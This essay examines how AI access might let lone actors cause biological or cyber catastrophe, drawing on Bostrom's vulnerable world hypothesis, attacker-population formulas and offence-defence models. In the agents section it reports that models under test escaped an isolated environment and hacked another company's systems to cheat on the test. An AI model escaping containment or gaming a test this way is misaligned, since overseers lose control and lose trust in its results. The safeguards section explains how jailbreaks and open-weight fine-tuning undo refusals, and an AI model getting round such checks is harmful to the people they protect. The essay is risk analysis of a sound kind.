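# Offence-dominant capabilities and weak actors: how access to AI could spread the means of catastrophic harm

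## Weak actors and the basic terms

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse, roughly, as the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm against the intent of its developer. Most misuse, such as fraud or image forgery, harms a few people at a time. A separate literature considers the possibility that misuse could kill very large numbers of people, even if the person responsible had no laboratory, large budget or organisation. It focuses mostly on biology and cyberattacks.

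Killing on a large scale takes both the wish and the ability. Few people have both, but AI may supply the ability to people who have only the wish. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a company that sells the kind of AI system he is worried about, makes this argument at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He suggests that people with the ability may even be less likely than others to have the wish. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. The loner who does want to kill lacks the training and the patience. An AI system that walked anyone through the work would give the loner the same ability as a trained virologist.

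The risk also grows with the number of actors who have the means to attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that when many actors hold a dangerous tool, one of them is enough to cause devastation, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends this idea to technology in general. If N people could carry out an attack, and each has a small probability p of doing so in a given year, the expected number of attacks that year is N × p. Wider access to the means raises N, while deterrence lowers p.

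Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how many people could engineer a virus for a lone attack and what share of them would try in a given year. He put the number at about 89,000, rising to about 981,000 if AI systems became competent coaches in laboratory work and in planning an operation. He put the share at about 1 in 100 million among those without a science degree and about 3 in 10 million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology. These estimates are judgements, and the ranges around the two totals span more than a factor of ten. Righetti takes trained biologists to be thirty times likelier to try than the untrained, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's picture. The choice of weapon may explain part of the difference, since biologists are the people most likely to think of a virus. In Righetti's model, the risk grows more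 slowly than the number of able people because most of the people AI would add come from groups less likely to try.

The objection that Amodei rates highest is that few people would want to carry out a biological attack. Most violent individuals are disturbed and erratic. A project lasting months may exceed their patience, and a disease that could infect its maker and cannot pick out its victims suits few of their fantasies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they depend on that population for recruits and legitimacy. Amodei replies that patient, ideological terrorists also exist, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and that the motive has to occur only once. His reply shows that the risk is above zero, but its size depends on how common such intent is,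 which nobody has measured directly.

### Actors and technologies

A weak actor is an individual or small group without the expertise, money or organisation that a mass-casualty attack has so far required. A powerful actor is a state, or an organisation with comparable expertise and resources. Righetti's scale of possible attackers shows how widely they differ. The lowest level is one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree, a basic set-up at home and $10,000 to $1 million. The highest is a world-class team, probably backed by a state, spending between $100 million and $10 billion. Some cases fit neither description well. A lone scientist with a doctorate and free use of a university laboratory has plenty of expertise but no organisation. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $60 million in today's money on its weapons.

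*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps, with the chance of success at each step depending on the actor's power. It finds that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step and a weak actor has a 50 per cent chance. Over five steps, their chances of success are 59 and 3 per cent, so ten weak actors together pose less danger than one powerful actor. With only two steps, the chances are 81 and 25 per cent, and the ten weak actors are about three times as likely a source as the powerful one. An AI system that removes steps would therefore change who the likely attacker is, as well as how likely an attack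 is.

Some critics think weak actors get too much attention. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a newsletter article, quotes Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who complain that AI companies fixate on a lone terrorist with a virus and leave states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". Amodei treats established powers using AI to seize control as a separate and probably bigger problem. The two problems call for different remedies, because a government can deter or negotiate with another government but may not know that a particular weak actor exists.

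The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, for a given kind of attack and given actors. A technology is offence-dominant if a small investment in attack can defeat a much larger investment in defence. In a dry forest, for example, one arsonist with a match can occupy hundreds of firefighters. Amodei sees a similar asymmetry in biology, where a disease spreads by itself, but detection, vaccination and treatment require organising enormous numbers of people quickly. He is more hopeful about computer networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that both attackers and defenders can use tools that find software flaws, either to exploit the flaws or to repair them, and that it remains uncertain which side gains more.

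Such a tool is dual-use, meaning that it is useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A lock-picking course, for example, is useful to both locksmiths and burglars. Dual-use technology is hard to restrict because a restriction may reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this problem the misuse-use tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They still defend restrictions where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a well-targeted restriction is available.

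### What an attack needs

An attack has five components. Intent is the wish to carry out the attack and the persistence to finish it. Knowledge is information that a book or web page can contain. Practical skill is the ability to do the work and to notice when it is going wrong. Materials include equipment and premises. Delivery means getting the weapon or hostile code to its victims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) summarises these components in a rule of thumb, threat = intent × capability, where capability consists of the last four. Because the two are multiplied, there is no threat if either is zero.

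Practical skill depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions do not fully convey. In a laboratory, this includes a steady hand, a sense of what a healthy culture looks like, and the judgement to adapt a published method that fails on the first attempt. A novice is a person with little or no training in the field at issue, so a gifted programmer can be a novice in virology. Novices lack the field's tacit knowledge almost by definition.

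A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, helps more with some of the five components than with others, and the pattern differs between the two main examples.

| Component | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not supplied, though easier means may tempt more people to try | Not supplied, with the same proviso |
| Knowledge | Largely supplied | Largely supplied |
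| Practical skill | Partly supplied, as coaching; the hands remain the user's | Increasingly supplied, by systems that write and run code |
| Materials | Not supplied | Mostly a computer and a connection, which the user already has |
| Delivery | Advice only | Partly supplied, since the whole attack travels over a network |

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* observes that knowledge has rarely been the only limiting factor, and the left-hand column shows why this matters. If a would-be attacker lacks materials or a means of delivery, even perfect instruction would help little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more alarmed, warning that AI guidance on design, sourcing and dispersal could put attacks once limited to states within reach of individuals. Even with guidance on sourcing, however, an attacker would still have to obtain the materials.

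In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Carter Musheno imagines a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place and AI adds others, but what matters is how far the actor still has to climb. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it cannot provide centrifuges, so an ordinary person stays far below the nuclear gate, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry may move noticeably closer. Whether a model is dangerous can therefore depend on who is using it.

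Uplift is the name for the distance gained. It means the improvement in what a person can achieve with AI over what the same person could achieve with other available resources, such as the internet. A cook who rescues a split sauce with a chatbot's advice has had no uplift if the first search result would have rescued it too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the capability of an assisted user schematically as

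C_eff = f(C_user, C_AI, X),

where C_user is what the user can do unaided, C_AI is the capability of the model, and X stands for outside access, for instance to tools. Uplift is then C_eff minus what the same user could reach with ordinary resources. Nothing in the expression guarantees a positive answer, and an unreliable model could leave a novice worse off than a textbook would. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI chiefly makes existing experts more efficient or brings novices into play. Only the second of these would enlarge the pool of attackers.

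### Three ways AI can help

The most modest form of help is to retrieve and explain information. A model can gather scattered material, put it into plain language and answer follow-up questions. Sceptics said in 2023 that search engines already did as much. Amodei answers that search engines never held all the necessary know-how, while Bengio and colleagues stress speed and context, saying that a novice reaches the relevant information faster with a model than by searching alone. Uplift is measured against what people can already do with the internet, so this kind of help has the least room to provide any.

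Troubleshooting goes further. The user describes what went wrong, or shows it in a photograph or video, and the model proposes a correction. Amodei compares this to technical support talking a confused customer through a repair, except that the conversation might last weeks or months. Righetti divides the model's role into a "lab coach" for bench work and an "ops coach" for planning and avoiding detection. Troubleshooting bears directly on tacit knowledge, long thought the hardest component for computers to provide, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that models can already provide some kinds of it. The user must still be able to carry out the advice and describe the result accurately.

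An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can plan and carry out a task with little supervision. The user's own skill matters least with agents, because the user only has to supply a goal. Agents can already carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in order to cheat on the test. The episode was not misuse in the sense used here, because no malicious user directed the models, but according to CSIS it showed models covering much of the cyber ladder autonomously. Biology is slower to follow. Agents can now operate some design software and laboratory equipment, but somebody must still obtain materials and do physical experiments. Agents also let one person do more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety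 and Security* notes that one person today can use a car as a weapon, and may in future be able to use a fleet.

### How a model is made and where safeguards act

Developers build a language model in stages, which Bengio and colleagues describe in detail. They first collect a large body of text, much of it from the internet. In data filtering, they remove dangerous material from this text so that the model never learns it. In pretraining, a learning procedure run on the text adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that encode what it has learned. Later training shapes how the model behaves, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The weights may still contain dangerous knowledge, which is why a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are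 meant to prevent, can sometimes bring it out.

Other safeguards apply after a model is trained. When a company hosts a model on its own computers, users can send requests and receive answers without having access to the weights. The company can run classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those classified as harmful. It can also monitor for patterns of abuse, close accounts and reserve its most capable systems for vetted customers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and modify them. The developer's classifiers and account checks then no longer apply, further training can undo the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Data filtering is the safeguard most likely to survive a download, because it leaves dangerous material out of the training data.

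### What would count as evidence

The claim about weak actors combines several claims, and different findings bear on each. Historical cases can show whether past groups and individuals failed because they lacked the ability or the will. AI help with technique matters a good deal if they had the will but struggled with technique, and less if their main problems were materials, secrecy or infighting. Formal models clarify when cheaper attacks favour weak actors and when defenders can keep up. Neither historical cases nor formal models provide much evidence about what current AI systems can do.

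Researchers test AI systems alone on relevant questions and tasks, and run trials that compare novices with and without AI. A high score by a system working alone shows that the help exists, while a trial shows whether an untrained person can use it. The strongest experimental support for the claim would be a trial in which novices with AI completed hard practical work far more often than novices with only the internet. A well-powered trial of current systems that found no difference would be strong evidence against the claim, at least for coaching. Records of real misuse are more direct evidence, particularly any case in which an unskilled person did what had previously taken an expert. Tests of safeguards are also relevant, because dangerous help adds little danger if no weak actor can extract it from a model.

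Each of these is limited in biology, because law, treaties and prudence keep researchers from testing the real thing. They use harmless procedures that resemble it instead, and Bengio and colleagues list this among the reasons for continuing uncertainty about the size of the risk. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the barriers to a biological attack are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of ten years without one.

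## The philosophical argument: Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea or invention, and it cannot be put back once drawn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign that people have been especially careful about what they invent.

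### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Irritated, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both so difficult and expensive to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, using only glass, a metal object and a battery.

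Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Perhaps he could have convinced the US government to close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason and someone would have leaked it. Scientists abroad would also have made the discovery independently. The government could have banned glass and seized batteries, but plenty of both would have stayed in circulation, and extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have blown up cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions eventually bring the bombings under control, while in his pessimistic version the bombings continue until society is too damaged to build another bomb.

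Physicists in 1933 had no way to know whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make. The difficulty of enriching uranium is a fact of nature, not a safety measure that anyone chose.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

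Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and defines it by three features. First, preventive policing is limited, and states cannot watch their territory closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, global governance is limited, and states have no reliable way of solving problems together when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

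For Bostrom, an event counts as devastation if it does no less harm than killing 15 per cent of all people alive, or than cutting global GDP by more than half for over ten years. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, which is proportionally more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The fall in GDP would also be far larger than in the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

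Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The words "at some point" in the hypothesis make it easier to defend but less useful as a guide to action, because governments would have little reason to act now on a black ball five centuries away. The more specific worry about AI is that a system could matter even if it is not itself a black ball, because it might make an existing grey ball much easier to use.

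### Ease and destructiveness

A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom uses two imaginary cases to show that a technology can be less destructive and still qualify if it is easier to use, and vice versa.

In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, but a rich terrorist organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would be much more dangerous than in our world. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people could spend the year producing a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years. The attackers' task is equally hard in both scenarios,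 but in the second, one group's success is enough to cause a global catastrophe.

If each attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 attacks to kill 15 per cent of the world's population. The original "easy nukes" case is dangerous because so many people could build a bomb that hundreds of them might do so without coordinating. Fewer attacks would be needed if each did more harm. A single release of a contagious disease could in principle cause devastation. Amodei considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people, so they would probably have to reach Bostrom's threshold through many separate incidents or through economic damage.

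### Why states are a different problem

Bostrom's typology also includes the Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and face incentives to use them. His example is a Cold War in which either superpower could have destroyed all of the other's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack. In the real Cold War, either side could have retaliated from submarines hidden at sea, which made a first strike unattractive. If both sides had been able to track submarines, each would have feared an imminent attack by the other, and that fear could have driven even a cautious leader to strike first.

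A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology causes devastation by accident, as when a physics experiment destroys the planet.

The contrast between Type-1 and Type-2a explains why deterrence and treaties suit states better than weak actors. If each of the nine nuclear states had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year, the world could expect an attack about every 110,000 years. So nine actors are dangerous only if circumstances make an attack look sensible to their leaders. Other governments can change those circumstances by threatening retaliation or agreeing to inspections. Bostrom adds that friendlier attitudes among even a few governments could help a great deal, because a first-strike advantage would cause less alarm between two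 countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden.

A member of the apocalyptic residual has already accepted the personal consequences of an attack. Threats may still stop extortionists and others who hope to profit, so deterrence reduces the number of possible attackers but does not eliminate them. Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. A treaty cannot bind a person who is not a party to it, but it can oblige states to police their residents.

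Amodei makes a related distinction between seizing power and causing destruction. Seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, so he worries most about the strongest actors doing it. Destruction requires little strength if defence is much harder than attack, and the threat then comes mainly from the most numerous actors, who are likely to be small.

### The population argument

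Bostrom thinks the danger in "easy nukes" "almost follows from the law of large numbers". People differ so much in character and circumstances that almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, will be taken by some fraction of them, and even a small fraction of a large enough population is a lot of people.

If N able people act independently, each with a probability p of a successful attack in a given year, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one successful attack is

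1 − (1 − p)^N.

For illustration, the table sets p, the chance that an able person tries and succeeds, at one in a million.

| Able people | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The chance of an attack in a year rises from negligible in the top row to better than even in the bottom row only because more people are able to carry one out, not because anyone is more malicious.

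Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would survive if any of N actors could end it. The median survival time is roughly 0.7/(N × p) years. As a proxy for N, he used the number of people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which was about 180,000. With that N and a p of one in a million, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median survival time of 3.8 years.

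That result assumes that a genetic technique for ending civilisation exists, though nobody has yet described one, and that all 180,000 people could use it. Sotos counts an actor only if they can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on the necessary scale. He puts N for nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. By the same standard, an AI system that taught a million people some virology might add very few of them to N.

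The value of p matters just as much. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to an undeterrable apocalyptic residual, but he offers no data for the figure. It is also a share of the population, which differs from a yearly rate of attack because some of those people would never try and others would fail. At Righetti's rate for people without a science degree, the chance of an attempt among a million able people would be about 1 per cent a year, compared with 63 per cent in the table.

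Figures in Transformer allow a rough check on p among experts. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest biological attack of modern times remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Over 25 years, people receiving doctorates at that rate would accumulate about three million person-years. If one in a million carried out a successful attack each year, we would expect about three attacks in that time, and none has been deadlier than the letters. The true rate among trained biologists is therefore probably lower, unless most of them lacked the means for a serious attack, which is quite possible.

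### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats attackers as independent, but killers often copy one another. Amodei points out that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the switch. Imitation would bunch attacks together, so more years would have none and more would have several. If one attack is enough for devastation, bunching makes a disaster in any given year somewhat less likely than the formula implies. But it makes devastation more likely in a case like "easy nukes", where many attacks are needed and Bostrom expects the first destroyed city to give everybody the idea.

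Using a single value of p also hides uncertainty about p. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack among a million able people drops from 63 to 43 per cent. Differences between individuals matter too, because one person can account for most of the danger. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* considers 2,755 actors, each with a one in a million chance of attacking in a year, which gives a median survival time of 251 years. If just one of them has a 15 per cent chance instead, the median falls to 4.2 years.

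The most disputed assumption is that ability is unrelated to intent. Amodei suspects that people with more ability currently tend to have less intent to cause harm, and that AI would break this link. He builds on a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote about 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups commit new kinds of abuse without large facilities or rare materials.

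Some invented numbers show how breaking the link would affect the expected number of attacks. Suppose that 10,000 experts can carry out an attack and that each has a 1-in-10-million chance of doing so in a year. AI then gives the same ability to a million other people, each with a one-in-a-million chance. This raises the number of people able to attack about a hundredfold and the expected number of attacks about a thousandfold. In Righetti's estimates, by contrast, experts are more likely to attack than other people.

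Amodei's evidence for the negative correlation is thin. He mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. Both were skilled, and Amodei argues that such cases attract attention because they are rare. He also responds to evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, arguing that if an attack requires high ability, those who succeed will have it whatever the correlation in the wider population. This point about selection is sound, but it also means that the education of successful terrorists cannot support his view. His better evidence is that crimes requiring little ability, such as school shootings, attract a different kind of person. He predicts that many more such people would attempt mass killing by other means if skill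 were no longer an obstacle.

People who intend harm may also seek out the ability to cause it. Sotos considers someone who learns a dangerous technology in order to end civilisation, and whose p is therefore 1. In his model, one such person is enough to end it at once. AI might be especially useful to someone like this, because they are already looking for help and willing to work at it.

Past attacks are too rare to show whether lack of skill or lack of motive has been the main obstacle. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because technology is limited, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

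### Bostrom's remedies

The hypothesis concerns what happens by default, and Bostrom gives four ways to change that default: restrict technological development, alter the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance.

Bostrom has little hope for a general halt to technology, because nearly everyone in the world would have to stop inventing things. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour restraint in particular areas, such as laser enrichment of uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. More broadly, he favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. This may only delay the danger if attack keeps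 its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

Changing people's motives looks even less promising for Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether causing devastation with a new technology would require one willing person, a hundred or ten thousand. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the required number lies between its new size and its old size, an interval of about 0.3 of a power of ten. If each power of ten is equally likely, the chance of this is 10 per cent when the possible numbers span three powers of ten and 5 per cent when they span six. He makes an exception for the early years of a technology that only a few specialists can use, when screening the staff of the relevant laboratories could reduce the risk considerably.

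The remaining options are policing and governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that such a system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

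Policing by individual states would not be enough if one successful attack could kill billions of people worldwide, because a single country that refused to monitor its residents would expose everybody else. Bostrom therefore thinks that some Type-1 vulnerabilities would also require strong global governance. He doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. A surveillance system would take years to build, but governments might have only days or hours to respond after a scientific article appeared and a blog post explained how to misuse its findings. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer control of DNA synthesis.

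### Objections

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that destruction is getting easier. He notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but says none of them has shown him a data series with such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality rose ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

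This is a good objection to anyone who claims that the trend already exists, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a future discovery. In the world of "easy nukes", a graph of the damage done by individuals would have looked flat until shortly after 1933. Sandberg's observation about support teams also suggests how AI might end the flat trend. If the need for a large team keeps the worst weapons out of individuals' hands, an AI system that could do much of the team's work would remove part of the obstacle. Whether current systems can do this is an empirical question, so Hanson's request for data applies here too.

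Hanson also complains that Bostrom examines the unfamiliar benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for unfamiliar dangers. He invokes the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law" and fears that unlikely, extreme scenarios will make bad policy. Bostrom says little about the dangers because he considers them well known, but he lists several. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or allow an intolerant majority to suppress everyone else. A world government could fall into the hands of a bad ideology, with no rival state left to show a better way. Amodei, who takes the threat from weak actors very seriously, also warns that overreacting to it could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

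Universal surveillance would also have to find very few people among very many. If 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people were plotters, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The ratio in this example is ten times higher, although a flag might lead only to a few questions.

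Bostrom replies that good design could limit abuse, for instance by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. These points are reasonable, but they do not show that the exchange would be worthwhile. A government that could watch everyone would itself be an exceptionally powerful actor. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that rulers with automated police and workers might have less reason to fear their own populations, and he classes mass killing by such rulers as a form of Type-2a vulnerability. His remedy for weak actors could therefore increase the danger from powerful ones. He claims only to have identified a reason in favour of stronger policing and governance, not to have shown that it outweighs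 the reasons against.

Protective technology would avoid much of this difficulty, because a vaccine or a clean air supply works without anyone knowing who the attacker is. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once people can afford to prevent the damage, but notes that there may be no adequate protection against some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones. Sotos believes defence generally lags behind attack. Amodei supports early detection of outbreaks, air purification and faster vaccines, though he expects them to remain a secondary defence against biological attacks until technology improves.

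The population formula can be used to estimate how much protection would be necessary. With a million people able to attack and p at one in a million, a defence that stopped nine attacks in ten would lower the yearly chance of a successful one from 63 to about 10 per cent. If the number of people able to attack then grew to ten million, the chance would return to 63 per cent.

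## Formal models: when technology favours attack over defence

Scholars of war have long asked how much defence it takes to stop a given level of attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the question its modern form in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that a state arming for its own safety can frighten its neighbours into arming too. Jervis argued that the dilemma gets worse when attack is easier than defence, because every state then has more to fear from the others. He compared the ease of attack and defence by how much a state must spend on defence to offset a given amount spent on attack, and by how much a state gains by striking first.

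Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $3 million army to defeat a $1 million army, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the defender has the advantage.

This theory concerns states that want land, which have to defeat an army and then stay. An attacker who only wants to destroy does not have to hold anything or even survive. The defender can no longer concentrate on a border, because any hospital, power station or crowd might be the target. Jervis's mechanism also no longer applies, since a weak actor has no territory and does not attack out of fear of a neighbour's army. The balance still matters, but mainly because it affects how many people can carry out a successful attack, which is the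 N in the population formula.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics of the theory complained that the offence-defence balance had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics had exaggerated the difficulty. Their reply is more convincing for conquest, where military budgets and captured territory can be measured, than for cyberattacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reports that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by six orders of magnitude. People also use "balance" to mean different things, including the likelihood of conflict, each side's spending, the damage done and the inconvenience of using passwords.

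Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, but they must get past every layer of defence on a network that the defender designed and can watch. He expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others. Nobody knows how much weight each advantage deserves, so they cannot simply be added up. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask whether AI shifts the advantage towards attackers or defenders.

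The objection defeats the general claim that "AI favours attack", but it is weaker against a claim about a particular attack and a particular kind of attacker. Whether a criminal gang can extort money from a hospital is a separate question from whether a student can start an epidemic. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) therefore defines a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors.

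### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as a function of what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D),

where S is a measure of success, A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. The function need not depend only on the ratio of A to D. Suppose a country is building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good, because the attacker goes round it, so doubling the length of the wall much more than doubles its value. If both countries double their spending, the ratio stays the same but the defender is better off.

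Their model of cyberattack concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users do not know about. A system has N flaws. Attacker and defender search for them independently, each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left, and no new flaws appear in the meantime. The attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed, so

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

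The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. With ten flaws, the results are as follows.

| Defender's effort | Undiscovered flaws the attacker obtains with equal effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough |

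When both sides put in little effort, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, the attacker increasingly rediscovers ones the defender already knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term OD-scaling for this pattern, in which growth first helps attack and then defence. They also find it in a model of ground invasion, where the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole front.

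The pattern holds only if the defender keeps up with the attacker. If the defender's effort stays at 5 while the attacker's rises from 1 to 10, the attacker's expected yield rises from 0.5 to 5 flaws. To return it to 0.5, the defender would have to raise its effort to 9.5. The defender can offset a tenfold increase by less than doubling its effort only because the system has so few flaws. With 1,000 flaws and the same starting efforts, the defender would have to go from 5 to about 900.

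Better AI tools for finding software flaws act like extra investment by both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect them, other things being equal, to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run, provided that defenders eventually find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. They add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. A weak actor who rents the same AI model as everyone else might mostly find flaws that have already been fixed, but only if defenders searched first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, supports the condition that defenders search first, because in it equal gains in capability do not benefit the defender but a head start does.

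### Why software and pathogens may differ

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient, though not necessary, for OD-scaling. They picture a conflict as a set of attack vectors, which are points where an attack might get in.

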